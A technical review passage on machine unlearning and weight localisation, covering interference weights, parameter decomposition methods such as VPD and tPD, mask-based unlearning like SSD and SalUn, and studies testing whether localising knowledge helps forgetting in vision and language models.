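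The other option is to change the representation so that A no longer depends on B's direction. Samanta and colleagues' trainable encoder largely did this, but only when B continued to appear in the inputs. This doesn't require a free dimension for every feature, since 15 features still had to fit into four activations. Distillation goes further by training another network from scratch, whose representation never had to include B, but this takes much of the computation that unlearning is supposed to save.

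## Interference between weights, and splitting weights into components

When features overlap, the connections between them overlap too. Suppose one layer of a network represents fur and the next represents dogs. Usually no single weight connects the two features, because each is a direction spread over many neurons. Their effective connection is a virtual weight:

V_ji = *r*_j · (W*e*_i).

Here *e*_i is the direction of feature *i* in the first layer, W is the matrix of weights between the layers, and *r*_j is the direction the next layer uses to read off feature *j*. If feature *i* rises by one unit, the score for feature *j* before any ReLU changes by V_ji.

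If two layers have 512 activations each, there are 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights between them. If each layer represents 5,000 features, those weights must determine 25 million virtual weights, one for each pairing of a feature in the first layer with a feature in the second, so training can't set every virtual weight independently.

This creates unwanted connections in the example of three features at 120° to each other. B's direction is minus the sum of A's and C's, so for any output *j*, V_jB = −(V_jA + V_jC). If A and C each raise the output by 1, B must lower it by 2, even if B should have no effect on it.

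### Useful and accidental connections

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls this weight superposition and calls the unwanted connections interference weights. It studies both in the small network of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses features and reconstructs them as ReLU(WᵀW*x* + b). The matrix WᵀW holds a virtual weight from every feature to every output, but the network needs only the diagonal ones, which copy each feature to its own output. When five features have directions of length 1 that form a pentagon, each has a weight of 1 to its own output, 0.31 to two of the others and −0.81 to the remaining two.

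In their first experiment, 2,000 trained weights compressed 100 features into 20 activations, which gave 10,000 virtual weights. They trained the network twice from different random seeds. The diagonal virtual weights were clearly positive both times, but the off-diagonal ones were unrelated between the two networks.

Olah and colleagues give two definitions of interference weights. Under the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, which is roughly the value it would take if training could set every virtual weight freely. Under the second, a virtual weight is real if setting it alone to zero raises the loss, and interference otherwise.

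These definitions can give different results. A virtual weight of 0.8 with an ideal value of 1 contains an interference of −0.2 under the first definition, but it is entirely real under the second if the network does worse without it. Both definitions take a lot of compute to apply to a large network, because the first requires training a hugely expanded copy of the network and the second requires a separate test for every pair of features.

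Checking the size of a virtual weight takes less computation, but it doesn't reliably show whether the weight is real or interference. In a second experiment, a network compressed 128 features into 16 activations, and the features had to influence each other in a sparse random pattern. Some interference weights were then as large as real ones, so no size cutoff could separate the two. Olah and colleagues describe all of these results as very preliminary.

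### One weight for two features

One weight can also be useful for two unrelated features. In an example from Olah and colleagues, a network must double the values of an antipodal pair of features, A and B, which share one activation, *h* = *x*_A − *x*_B. Multiplying *h* by a single weight of 2 doubles both, and the network then reads A as ReLU(2*h*) and B as ReLU(−2*h*).

A larger network with a separate activation for each feature would need two weights of 2. The compressed network's weight is more like the maximum of these than their sum, which would be 4. Subtracting a weight of 2 to remove B would therefore leave nothing for A.

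Features at other angles share their weights only partly, so it is less clear whether a weight should count as one unit or several.

### Expanding a language model into virtual weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a network trained on real text. They trained a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in English text and computer code. It has 2.9 million weights and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, but its parts pass information to each other through a list of only 256 activations.

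They replaced the model's neurons with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret, and added a correction for whatever the replacement missed. Then they multiplied the matrices together to get a virtual weight for every connection between tokens, positions, features and output scores. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than a hundred for each original weight.

Turner and colleagues give the example of the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" leads to the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects predictions, it makes them worse. A large connection here would not have reduced the training loss, so they attribute its size to the 256 activations it has to pass through.

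They scored virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a direct connection of size *w* from the current token to a possible next token, it is the average over the data of

½*w*²*p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to that next token. The contribution is zero wherever the connection's starting token isn't the current one. If *w* = 3, each use contributes about 0.0045 when *p* is 0.001 and 0.945 when *p* is 0.3. A large weight can therefore have little effect if it supports a token that the rest of the model makes very unlikely. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is around a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

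Helpfulness is the average change in loss when someone deletes the weight. For the same kind of connection, each use changes the loss by

log(1 − *p*(1 − e^−*w*)),

plus *w* if the supported token really does come next. The logarithm is negative for any positive *w*. For "utions" after "IN", the extra *w* never applies, so deleting the weight always lowers the loss.

Across the model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In each family of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. A weight's size was a less reliable sign of whether it helped. The largest weights from one feature for Chinese text were very helpful, but the largest weights from a feature for European word endings connected it to Arabic script and were useless or harmful.

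Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective. The loss was 3.38 nats before pruning (a nat is the unit of loss computed with natural logarithms).

| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 0.011 nats |
| 85% | 0.070 nats |

Removing 99% left about as many virtual weights as the transformer has original weights, but it seriously damaged the model.

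In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, though some of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones. So this model has many harmful connections, but most of them do very little damage.

These prunings don't show how to edit the transformer because, as Turner and colleagues point out, deleting a virtual weight doesn't correspond to an edit of any original weight. The direct connection from "IN" to "utions" is the dot product of two lists of 256 numbers, one for "IN" as an input and one for "utions" as an output. Changing the first list affects everything the model computes from "IN", and changing the second affects the score for "utions" after every token. Even the smallest change to the first list that removes the connection would alter the connections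 from "IN" to most other tokens, because 4,096 output directions can't all be perpendicular in 256 dimensions.

### Shared connections without shared functions

Attribution maps score original weights, and each original weight contributes to many virtual weights. One weight might contribute mostly to useful connections for cats and mostly to interference for trucks. Suppose deleting it raises the cat loss by 0.5 and lowers the truck loss by 0.1. The ablation score shows that the weight hurts performance on trucks, but the gradient and Fisher scores ignore the sign, so either could put the weight in both masks.

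Two classes can therefore share a large connection without sharing a function, and removing it might even help the class that is kept. Scores like those of Shomali and colleagues can favour a connection such as the one from "IN" to "utions", which is large but hardly changes the output.

It isn't clear how much of the overlap in the earlier measurements comes from interference. Turner and colleagues studied connections in one tiny model and didn't compare topics. If deleting the shared weights makes the model worse at both classes, interference alone can't explain the overlap.

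### Components that add up to the weights

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find better units than single weights. It splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, and one component can include a part of every weight. The earlier two-weight network, with weights (3, 1), has a simple decomposition:

| | Weights | Output for the retained input (1, 1) | Output for the forget input (1, −1) |
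|---|---|---|---|
| First component | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| Second component | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Whole network | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |

Both inputs depend on both weights, so their Jaccard overlap in weights is 1. But each input depends on only its own component, so their overlap in components is 0. Deleting the second component leaves the weights (2, 2), which is the clean removal found earlier.

If the input (1, 0) must also be retained, deleting the second component would reduce its output from 3 to 2, because the first component contributes 2 and the second contributes 1. Splitting weights into components can reveal a separation that isn't visible in individual weights, but only if the separation already exists.

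Researchers can write a network's weights as a sum in infinitely many ways, so they need criteria for a good decomposition. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), from 2025, looks for simple components, only a few of which are needed for each input. Each component is as large as the whole network, so APD takes a lot of memory, and *AI Engram* (2026) describes it as highly sensitive to its settings. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) uses smaller components and tests them with random ablations.

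The interpretability company Goodfire released a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), in May 2026. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decompose almost all the weight matrices in a small language model.

### How VPD finds components

VPD starts by splitting each weight matrix into simple parts:

W = Σ_c U_cV_cᵀ + Δ.

Each product U_cV_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix that adds (V_c · *h*)U_c to the output, where *h* is the vector of incoming activations. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes such parts as reading one direction (here V_c) and writing another (U_c). A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, so features in superposition can each have their own part. Adding the remainder, Δ, makes the sum of the parts equal the original matrix exactly, and training keeps Δ small.

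A separate network then estimates each part's causal importance, *g*, at every position in a text. A value of 0 means that deleting the part at that position wouldn't change the model's output, and a value of 1 means that it would. A penalty on the total importance pushes most values towards 0.

VPD tests these estimates during training by ablating parts of the model. It multiplies each part by a number between its estimated importance, *g*, and 1, so a part with importance 1 stays intact, while a part with importance 0 can keep any fraction of its strength. The output must stay close to the original model's for every permitted combination. VPD tries some combinations at random and finds others adversarially, using an optimiser to search for those that change the output most.

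Checking that parts are unimportant requires deleting them in many combinations, not just all together. If one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so both would seem unimportant even though deleting either one alone shifts the score by 5. Testing many combinations also rules out a decomposition that works like a lookup table, with a separate component for every text.

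Another penalty discourages components that are important on many inputs. Without it, one component could combine several unrelated mechanisms that the model never uses at the same time. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where some components seemed to perform two unrelated computations, one when V_c · *h* was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. This resembles an antipodal pair, so two topics can use the same component for unrelated computations.

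### A 67-million-parameter model in parts

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 of its matrices into about 10,000 parts, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. An average of 205 parts, or 2.1%, were important at any one position.

The original model had a loss of 2.71. With all the parts but not the remainder, the loss was 2.72. Random ablations of the less important parts raised it to 2.84, and keeping only the parts with an importance above 0.5 raised it to 3.02. The original model had already reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training, so the decline in quality is larger than it looks.

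Adversarial ablations did more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured it by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. A 20-step search found a combination of ablations with a divergence of 0.83, and a 320-step search found one with a divergence of 40.2. Deleting all the model's weight matrices gave a divergence of 67.2.

Parts that the method labels unimportant can matter a lot in certain combinations. Perfect robustness may not be the right goal, because an adversary can exploit random interference from parts that play almost no role in normal use. The researchers don't know how much robustness is enough, but they suggest judging it by the deletions someone would realistically make.

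### Can overlapping classes have separate components?

Two short prompts give a rough idea of how much similar tasks overlap in this model. The model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" with probability 0.586, and "his" after "The prince lost" with probability 0.512. Bushnaq and colleagues used adversarial ablations to search for the parts each prediction needs. They found 150 for the princess and 160 for the prince, with 95 in common at the same positions, which is a Jaccard overlap of 0.44.

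The difference between the two sets makes sense, because the prince's set lacks the parts that carry the information that the princess is female. Deleting just one of these parts changes the model's top prediction for the princess to "his". Some of the shared parts respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. A model retrained on data without princesses would probably still need something similar.

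But the overlap depends heavily on how the researchers selected the parts. When they selected them without random or adversarial ablations, they found six parts for each sentence, with none in common. On their own, the six for the princess sentence gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model, but this fell below 0.0005 under adversarial ablation of the other parts. The same two sentences in the same decomposition can therefore have an overlap of 0 if each set only has to be sufficient on its own, or 0.44 if it must also withstand changes to the other parts.

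Some sharing remains under any reasonable selection. One part that makes the model attend to recent tokens is important at 96.7% of positions, so almost any two topics will share it. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) shows a more extreme case in a toy network, where five features pass through a layer that copies two activations unchanged. Decomposition gives each feature its own part on the way in and on the way out, but the copying layer has only two parts, and both are always active.

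The components also vary between decompositions. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that in two decompositions of the 67-million-parameter model with different random seeds, the best-matching components had average cosines of only 0.48 between their output directions and 0.51 between their input directions. Some of this variation is harmless, since several components can make up one larger mechanism in different ways. But a mask made of components, like a mask made of weights, still depends partly on how the researchers found it.

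### Editing an emoticon

Bushnaq and colleagues also used the decomposition to edit the model by hand. They wanted it to complete every emoticon with "o", as in the surprised face ":o". Characters such as ":" have many other uses, so the edit had to depend on context.

In one matrix, they found six components that respond to the first character of an emoticon but weakly or not at all to the same character elsewhere. They kept the input direction V of one component and replaced its output direction U with one that raises the score for "o", at various strengths. The matrix has about 2.4 million weights, and a change like this generally alters nearly all of them. An edit to one component can therefore change far more weights than a small mask would include.

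For comparison, they trained LoRAs, which are small added updates, on the same matrix. Training rewarded each LoRA for predicting "o" after the start of an emoticon and penalised changes to the 20 tokens on either side. The researchers then compared side effects at similar probabilities of "o":

| LoRA training data | Fewer side effects on nearby tokens | Fewer side effects on other text |
|---|---|---|
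| 10 examples | LoRA | Hand edit |
| 947 examples | LoRA | LoRA |

The hand edit therefore did better than the LoRA only on text far from emoticons, and only when the LoRA had very little training data. Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked this task because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to emoticons. They also think a better edit is possible, since theirs didn't account for its effects on the next layer. The edit redirects one part and leaves the other five in place, so it doesn't test whether deleting components would remove the model's knowledge of emoticons.

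### Deleting components

Vigouroux and Sharkey tested deletion with targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), a version of the method that needs less compute. It finds only the parts that matter for chosen inputs and leaves everything else in the remainder. Their inputs were the beginnings of two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as", which the model completes with "np", and "import pandas as", which it completes with "pd".

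Decomposing the 67-million-parameter model on the two lines together gave 77 parts, 69 of which matched parts found by decomposing it on each line separately. Of these 69, 18 belonged to the first line, 19 to the second and 32 to both, for a Jaccard overlap of 0.46. A larger model with 12 layers gave 248 parts, again with some for each line and some for both. Deleting the parts specific to one line removed that line's completion and barely changed the model's predictions on other text, with a KL divergence below 0.01.

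These results show that two overlapping behaviours can be separated by deleting the components specific to one of them and leaving the shared components in place. But Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that short memorised sequences are an easy target.

Removing a broader ability, such as predicting CSS, a language that describes the appearance of web pages, was harder. The researchers found 1,638 parts for CSS in the smaller model, but many were also active on other text, so they couldn't simply delete them all. Instead, they deleted individual parts that were rarely active elsewhere, such as one for indentation. This made predictions on CSS worse and left those on other languages unchanged, but it removed only pieces of the ability. A preliminary test also suggested that the decomposition had missed some redundant mechanisms for CSS, which could keep working after the known ones were deleted.

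Factual knowledge has been even harder to remove selectively. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, applied VPD to the 67-million-parameter model and added a reward for components whose deletion would suppress one fact without affecting other behaviour. They tried six settings on each of 34 facts, and none worked. Weak edits left the fact in place, while stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts or general text. In some cases, the method selected the same components for different facts.

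Proud and Fram also used tPD on facts about film directors in Qwen3-1.7B, a larger language model. Deleting the selected components reduced accuracy from 0.90 to between 0.66 and 0.70 before it damaged other film facts. This was more specific than deleting random pieces, clearly in one decomposition but only slightly in the other. An unlearning method that didn't first locate components lowered accuracy by about 0.70, though they didn't check how much damage it did at that point.

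The facts may still be separable despite these failures. The film experiment covered only some of the layers in ten of the model's blocks, so copies of a fact elsewhere could have survived. The components may also have been too coarse, because tPD can merge two mechanisms into one component if the chosen inputs always use them together. A finer decomposition might separate these facts, or confirm that neighbouring facts depend on the same components.

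## Forgetting a class by editing only selected weights

Splitting a network into components takes a lot of computation and has so far failed to isolate most facts. Many unlearning methods instead score the network's existing weights by their relevance to the forget class, select some and change only those. If the selected weights matter mostly for the forget class, the edit should remove it with little damage to the other classes. Recent experiments have tested whether the selection helps, mainly by editing randomly chosen weights instead.

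### Shrinking specialised weights

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2023, edits the weights directly, with no further training. Its starting point is a crude rule: set every weight to zero if its Fisher score for the forget class is above zero. Foster and colleagues point out that this would ruin the retained classes, because most weights matter at least a little for both. SSD therefore compares a weight's score for the forget class, F_f, with its score for all the training data, F_D. It changes the weight only if

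F_f > αF_D,

and then multiplies it by

β = min(λF_D/F_f, 1).

A higher α limits the edit to more specialised weights, and a lower λ shrinks them further. Here is how the rule treats two weights in a network with a hundred classes, with α = 10 and λ = 1:

| | Shared weight | Specialised weight |
|---|---|---|
| Value before | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fisher score, forget class | 8 | 8 |
| Fisher score, all training data | 4 | 0.4 |
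| Ratio | 2 | 20 |
| Multiplier | none | 0.05 |
| Value after | 0.6 | 0.03 |

If the Fisher scores approximate the curvature of the loss, the diagonal formula predicts the effect of this edit. Lowering the specialised weight by 0.57 raises the forget class's loss by about ½ × 8 × 0.57² = 1.3 and the average loss over all the data by about 0.065. The same change to the shared weight would raise the forget class's loss by the same amount, but it would raise the average loss by 0.65, ten times as much.

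SSD also inherits the weaknesses of the diagonal formula. In the earlier two-weight network, changing the weights from (3, 1) to (2, 2) removes the forget output without damaging the retained output, but both weights have a ratio of 1. SSD would change neither weight at a threshold of 1 or more. At a lower threshold, it could only shrink both by the same factor, which would also damage the retained output.

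The threshold also depends on the number of classes, because "all the training data" includes the forget class. With ten classes of equal size, F_D is at least a tenth of F_f, so the ratio can't exceed 10 even for a weight that no other class uses, and a threshold of 10 would select nothing. With a hundred equal classes, the limit is 100. Foster and colleagues use all the data so that someone can compute F_D once and then delete the training set, and they argue that including the forget set makes a negligible difference when it is small. Their class-forgetting tests all used datasets with at least 20 classes.

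SSD did about as well as methods that train further on the retained data, as measured by accuracy and a common privacy test. But Yong and colleagues found that networks treated with SSD relearned the class faster than retrained models did, which suggests that SSD leaves some of the class's structure behind.

### Training selected weights

SalUn, also from 2023, selects weights by the size of the mean gradient. It computes the gradient of the loss on the forget set once, before any editing, and gives each weight a mask value *m*_i of 1 if its gradient is among the largest (usually the top half) and 0 otherwise. Then it trains the network on a combined loss, with wrong labels for the forget set and correct labels for the retained set. Each step is

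*w*_i ← *w*_i − η*m*_i ∂L/∂*w*_i,

where η is the step size and L the combined loss. Weights outside the mask never move.

Unlike SSD, SalUn doesn't check whether a weight also matters for the retained classes. Its mask can therefore include a weight that every class depends on, and only the loss term for the retained classes discourages harmful changes to that weight during training.

A mask computed at the start may also go out of date. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, studied SalUn in models that generate images from text and found that the number of neurons it would select changed after every training step. Their method, TRuST, selects neurons again throughout training. It made the removed concepts up to 14 times harder to bring back with adversarial prompts than existing methods. However, TRuST also uses a different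 score and a different loss, so re-selection may not be the main cause. If the selected set changes this quickly, it reflects the current state of training as much as where a concept is stored.

### Removing eight kernels

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, edited a network by deleting whole convolution kernels. The network was a ResNet-50 with 22,720 kernels, trained on ImageNet. They first estimated how much each kernel contributes to the result for each picture. They set a random 5% of the kernels to zero, recorded how far the correct class's score was above the highest wrong one, and repeated this 100,000 times with different random choices. They then fitted a linear regression for each picture to estimate every kernel's average contribution.

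Like Matryoshka attribution, this method can reveal redundant parts, because each run removes over a thousand kernels. The scores predicted the effect of new random deletions with a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.34 for scores from deleting one kernel at a time.

Their editing method, COAR-Edit, then compares a kernel's scores on pictures of the forget class with its scores on other pictures:

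τ = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f²/*n*_f + σ_r²/*n*_r).

Here μ_f and μ_r are the kernel's mean scores on *n*_f forget pictures and *n*_r reference pictures, and σ_f² and σ_r² are the variances of those scores. A kernel that helps every class equally has a τ near zero, even if it is important to the network. COAR-Edit removes a class by deleting the kernels with the highest τ.

Deleting eight kernels cut accuracy on the class "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20%. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, and no other class had a comparable drop. The edit also worked on sketches of the same objects. Shah and colleagues report similar results for other classes.

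So even in a network with a thousand classes, a few kernels can matter much more for one class than for the rest. This fits a 2018 finding that ablating a single unit often hurts recognition of only a few classes. But the edited network still recognised a fifth of the fences, and the experiment measured only its outputs. COAR-Edit is designed to leave shared kernels in place, so a probe might still find much of what the network uses to recognise fences.

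### Swapping the mask

None of these results shows that a method works because it chooses the right weights. SalUn, for example, combines a mask with a training objective, and the objective might succeed with any mask. Habbati and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They removed one class at a time, for ten classes per dataset, and repeated each removal with three random seeds. Every run used the same objective, learning rate and number of training passes, and only the mask differed. They compared SalUn's mask, a random mask, a mask of the weights with the highest Fisher scores, and no mask. Each mask covered half the weights.

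On CIFAR-10, all four versions reduced accuracy on the forget class to zero. To see what the network retained about the class, the researchers averaged the last-layer activations of five pictures from it to get a prototype. They then counted how many other pictures of the class were closer to this prototype than to any other class's prototype.

| Model | Recovery, CIFAR-10 | Recovery, CIFAR-100 |
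|---|---|---|
| SalUn mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| Fisher mask | 93.4% | 25.6% |
| No mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the choice of mask made almost no difference, and the class was about as recoverable as before unlearning (94.3%). Habbati and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out differences of more than five percentage points between any two of the masks.

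Linear probes identified the forget class 92.5% of the time after SalUn, compared with 87.4% in retrained models, which suggests that forgetting was incomplete even though the CIFAR-100 recovery rates matched the retrained model. Recovery varied too much between classes to show whether most of the masks were equivalent. The probe results varied less and ruled out a difference of more than five points on both datasets.

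Habbati and colleagues say they gave every picture in the forget set a random wrong label, but the labels may not have been random. After unlearning, the networks mostly labelled each CIFAR-10 class as the next one on the dataset's label list, so airplanes became automobiles, automobiles became birds, and trucks, the last class, became airplanes. On CIFAR-100, apples became aquarium fish, pears became pickup trucks and tanks became telephones, which are also neighbours on that dataset's list.

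Habbati and colleagues attribute the pattern to the geometry of the activations, but similarity between classes wouldn't follow alphabetical order. More likely, the code gave every picture of a class the next label on the list. This doesn't undermine the comparison between masks, because they all used the same objective. But it might have raised recovery on CIFAR-10, because training a network to give a whole class one new label does little to push that class's pictures apart. Pictures of the forget class still formed a distinct cluster after unlearning with any of the masks, but not in retrained networks.

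The experiment also doesn't test one of the main arguments for masks, which is that they protect the retained classes. It compares only what remains of the forget class with each mask.

### Weak overlap or weak signal?

To explain the result, Habbati and colleagues measured how much SalUn's masks overlap:

| Compared with the forget class's mask | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask for another class | 0.397 | 0.405 |
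| Mask for the retained data | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| Mask for the same pictures with scrambled labels | 0.674 | 0.727 |
| Fisher mask for the forget class | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Chance | 0.333 | 0.333 |

They describe the masks for different classes as highly overlapping and conclude that SalUn selects largely the same weights for any class. The overlap of 0.397 is only weak evidence of sharing and doesn't support this conclusion. For masks of this size, it means that 57% of one mask's weights are also in the other, compared with 50% by chance.

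Their "specificity index" has the same problem. It is the excess over chance as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

(0.397 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.10.

They interpret this low value to mean that the masks are not class-specific. But the index measures overlap, so it would be 1 if every class selected the same weights. A value of 0.10 means that masks for different classes are nearly as different as random masks would be.

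Low overlap can mean that each class has its own important weights or that the scores are mostly noise. Computing a second mask from other pictures of the same class would help to decide between these explanations. If the two masks overlapped heavily, they would reflect the class, and if their overlap were also about 0.4, they would mostly reflect which pictures the researchers used. The high-overlap comparisons in the table all reuse the same pictures, so they show that the scores are repeatable for those pictures but not that they describe the class.

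SalUn's mask could plausibly be noisy, because a well-trained network already fits most of its training pictures. Those pictures contribute very little to the gradient, so a few difficult ones could largely determine the mask. This would also explain why a random mask works as well as SalUn's. But that result alone doesn't show that the mask is noisy, because the objective might work with any selection of weights, even if SalUn's mask did find the right ones.

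Differences between layers don't explain most of the small excess over chance. SalUn keeps 67% of the weights in ResNet-18's first block of layers and only 48% in the fourth, but allowing for such differences raises chance overlap only from 0.333 to about 0.338. The remaining excess might come from weights that matter for every class, or from neurons that are rarely active for any of them.

Habbati and colleagues also report that SalUn's masks overlap with random masks at exactly the chance level. Any fixed mask would do the same, so this result gives no information about SalUn.

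### Where the gradient is

Their main explanation is that the gradient is concentrated in the late layers. On CIFAR-10, the third and fourth blocks and the last layer together account for about 92% of the forget gradient's energy (the sum of the squared slopes). They argue that every mask therefore changes the same part of the network.

But those layers also contain about 94% of the weights, or 10.5 million of 11.2 million. If the energy were spread evenly over all the weights, they would have 94% of it:

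| Part of the network | Weights | Gradient energy, CIFAR-10 | Gradient energy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third and fourth blocks, last layer | 94% | 92% | 81% |
| Everything before them | 6% | 8% | 19% |

By this measure, the forget gradient isn't concentrated in the late layers. On CIFAR-100, the early weights have about three times their proportional share of its energy.

Energy is somewhat concentrated in the fourth block and the last layer, which contain 75% of the weights and, on CIFAR-10, roughly 83% of the energy. The gradient that SalUn follows during training, which is computed with wrong labels, has about 99% of its energy in these layers on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it has 89%, which is again below their share of the weights. Concentration can't be the general explanation if the masks perform alike on both datasets but the gradient is concentrated on only one.

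A simpler explanation is that the objective can be met in many ways when half the weights can be edited. Habbati and colleagues also tried masks with 10%, 30% and 70% of the weights on three classes per dataset, and SalUn's mask had no consistent advantage over a random one at any size.

They then tested their explanation by freezing the fourth block and the last layer, which left only 24.8% of the weights free to change. Those weights included the third block, which they counted as late in their 92% figure.

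| Model | Forget accuracy | Probe, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-100 | Recovery, CIFAR-10 | Recovery, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn mask | 0% | 98.0% | 92.5% | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Fourth block and last layer frozen | 0–4% | 96.8% | 92.2% | 92.1% | 59.0% |
| Retrained | 0% | 91.8% | 87.4% | 41.5% | 25.5% |

The networks stopped predicting the forget class even though the late layers, which had most of the gradient, couldn't change. Habbati and colleagues accept that this refutes part of their explanation, since an edit can stop a network from predicting a class without changing those layers.

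Freezing layers did affect prototype recovery on CIFAR-100, keeping it at 59.0%, close to the original 67.9%. Late edits reduced it to the retrained level, but linear probes did about equally well in both cases. Late edits seem to move the representations of the class's images without mixing them with those of other classes. Judging the networks by prototype recovery alone would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that SalUn had erased the class.

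### Localisation in language models

Language-model researchers have a similar dispute about localisation, which means finding the weights that store a piece of knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that they could change a fact by editing weights other than the ones localisation methods identified as storing it.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether locating the weights that store facts helps a language model forget them. They used 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, with 10% as the forget set. They treated each neuron's outgoing weights as a unit and studied the feed-forward layers, where earlier research suggests that models store many facts. They used three localisation methods to select 10% of these units each, then applied the same unlearning objective to each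 selection and to random ones.

Comparing methods at a single point can mislead, because one method may forget more while another retains more. The researchers blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in varying proportions, plotted retention against forgetting, and measured the area under the curve, where a larger area means a better trade-off.

| Units updated | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
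|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Selected by activation | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| Selected by MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| Selected by WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random selection did best in both models. The localisation methods may have failed to find the right units. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues created models in which they knew where the knowledge was. They trained a model on the retained set, then trained it on the forget set while allowing only a random 10% of the units to change. They then tried to unlearn the forget set by updating either those same units or a different random 10%.

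Knowing the right units gave no measurable advantage. With one objective on Llama, for example, the area was 0.593 for the right units and 0.586 for the wrong ones, and with another it was 0.619 and 0.625. Across four objectives and two models, none of the differences was significant (every *p* > 0.3). The lack of significance is weaker evidence than an equivalence test would provide, but the differences in average area were all below 0.01.

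Another experiment used a more direct objective, training the units to make each feed-forward layer's output match that of the model before it learned the forget set. The wrong units could do this about as well as the right ones. So changes in one part of a model can compensate for knowledge stored in another, leaving the weights that store it unchanged.

Whether this counts as forgetting depends on whether further training would bring the knowledge back. Lee and colleagues didn't test this, and mostly measured the models' outputs. The location might matter more for whether the knowledge returns than it does for the outputs.

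### Personal details in known weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this with models of one and seven billion parameters. They split 1,200 invented people into six groups and assigned each group a separate, randomly scattered 5% of the weights available for this purpose. During training, a text about someone in a group could change only that group's weights (a form of gradient routing), while ordinary text could change any weight. The people to forget came from three of the groups, and the people to retain came from the other three.

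The researchers then applied three existing unlearning methods and checked which weights had changed. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups changed more than one from outside them. On email addresses in the smaller model, the highest score of the three was 0.515, barely better than guessing. It came from SimNPO, which lowers the probability of the unwanted answers and can change any weight. An "oracle" allowed to change only the right weights scored 0.915.

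| Method | Tokens still correct, forgotten emails | Tokens still correct, retained details |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 100.0% |

SimNPO removed most of the email addresses and kept all the details it was meant to keep, while changing the right weights barely more than the wrong ones. This agrees with Lee and colleagues. The oracle did better on emails but worse on phone numbers in the same model, where 6.3% of tokens remained correct after the oracle and 1.7% after SimNPO.

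Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten details. They trained the edited models to answer questions about other people and prompted them 200 times for each forgotten detail. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO was just as resistant as the oracle to leaking phone and driver's licence numbers.

They conclude that precise targeting makes forgetting more robust, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of targeting. The oracle also uses a different objective, which raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retained set. A fairer comparison would run that objective on a random mask of the same size, much as Lee and colleagues did with theirs.

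In early experiments, some methods did poorly when the details to forget and the details to retain were of the same type, such as email addresses, so the researchers used different types for the two sets. The two groups' personal details were stored in entirely separate weights, so overlap between those weights didn't cause the difficulty. The model probably uses much of the same computation to process any request for an email address, and an unlearning method can disrupt that computation instead of the stored details.

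### When localisation helps

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, are more favourable to localisation. They found that how long forgetting lasted varied widely with the method used to select the components to train. An earlier workshop version, *Robust Knowledge Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations*, reports that training the components involved in particular steps of recalling a fact had fewer side effects than training without localisation. The forgetting also held up better when the researchers changed the format of the questions or tried to retrain the model on the facts.

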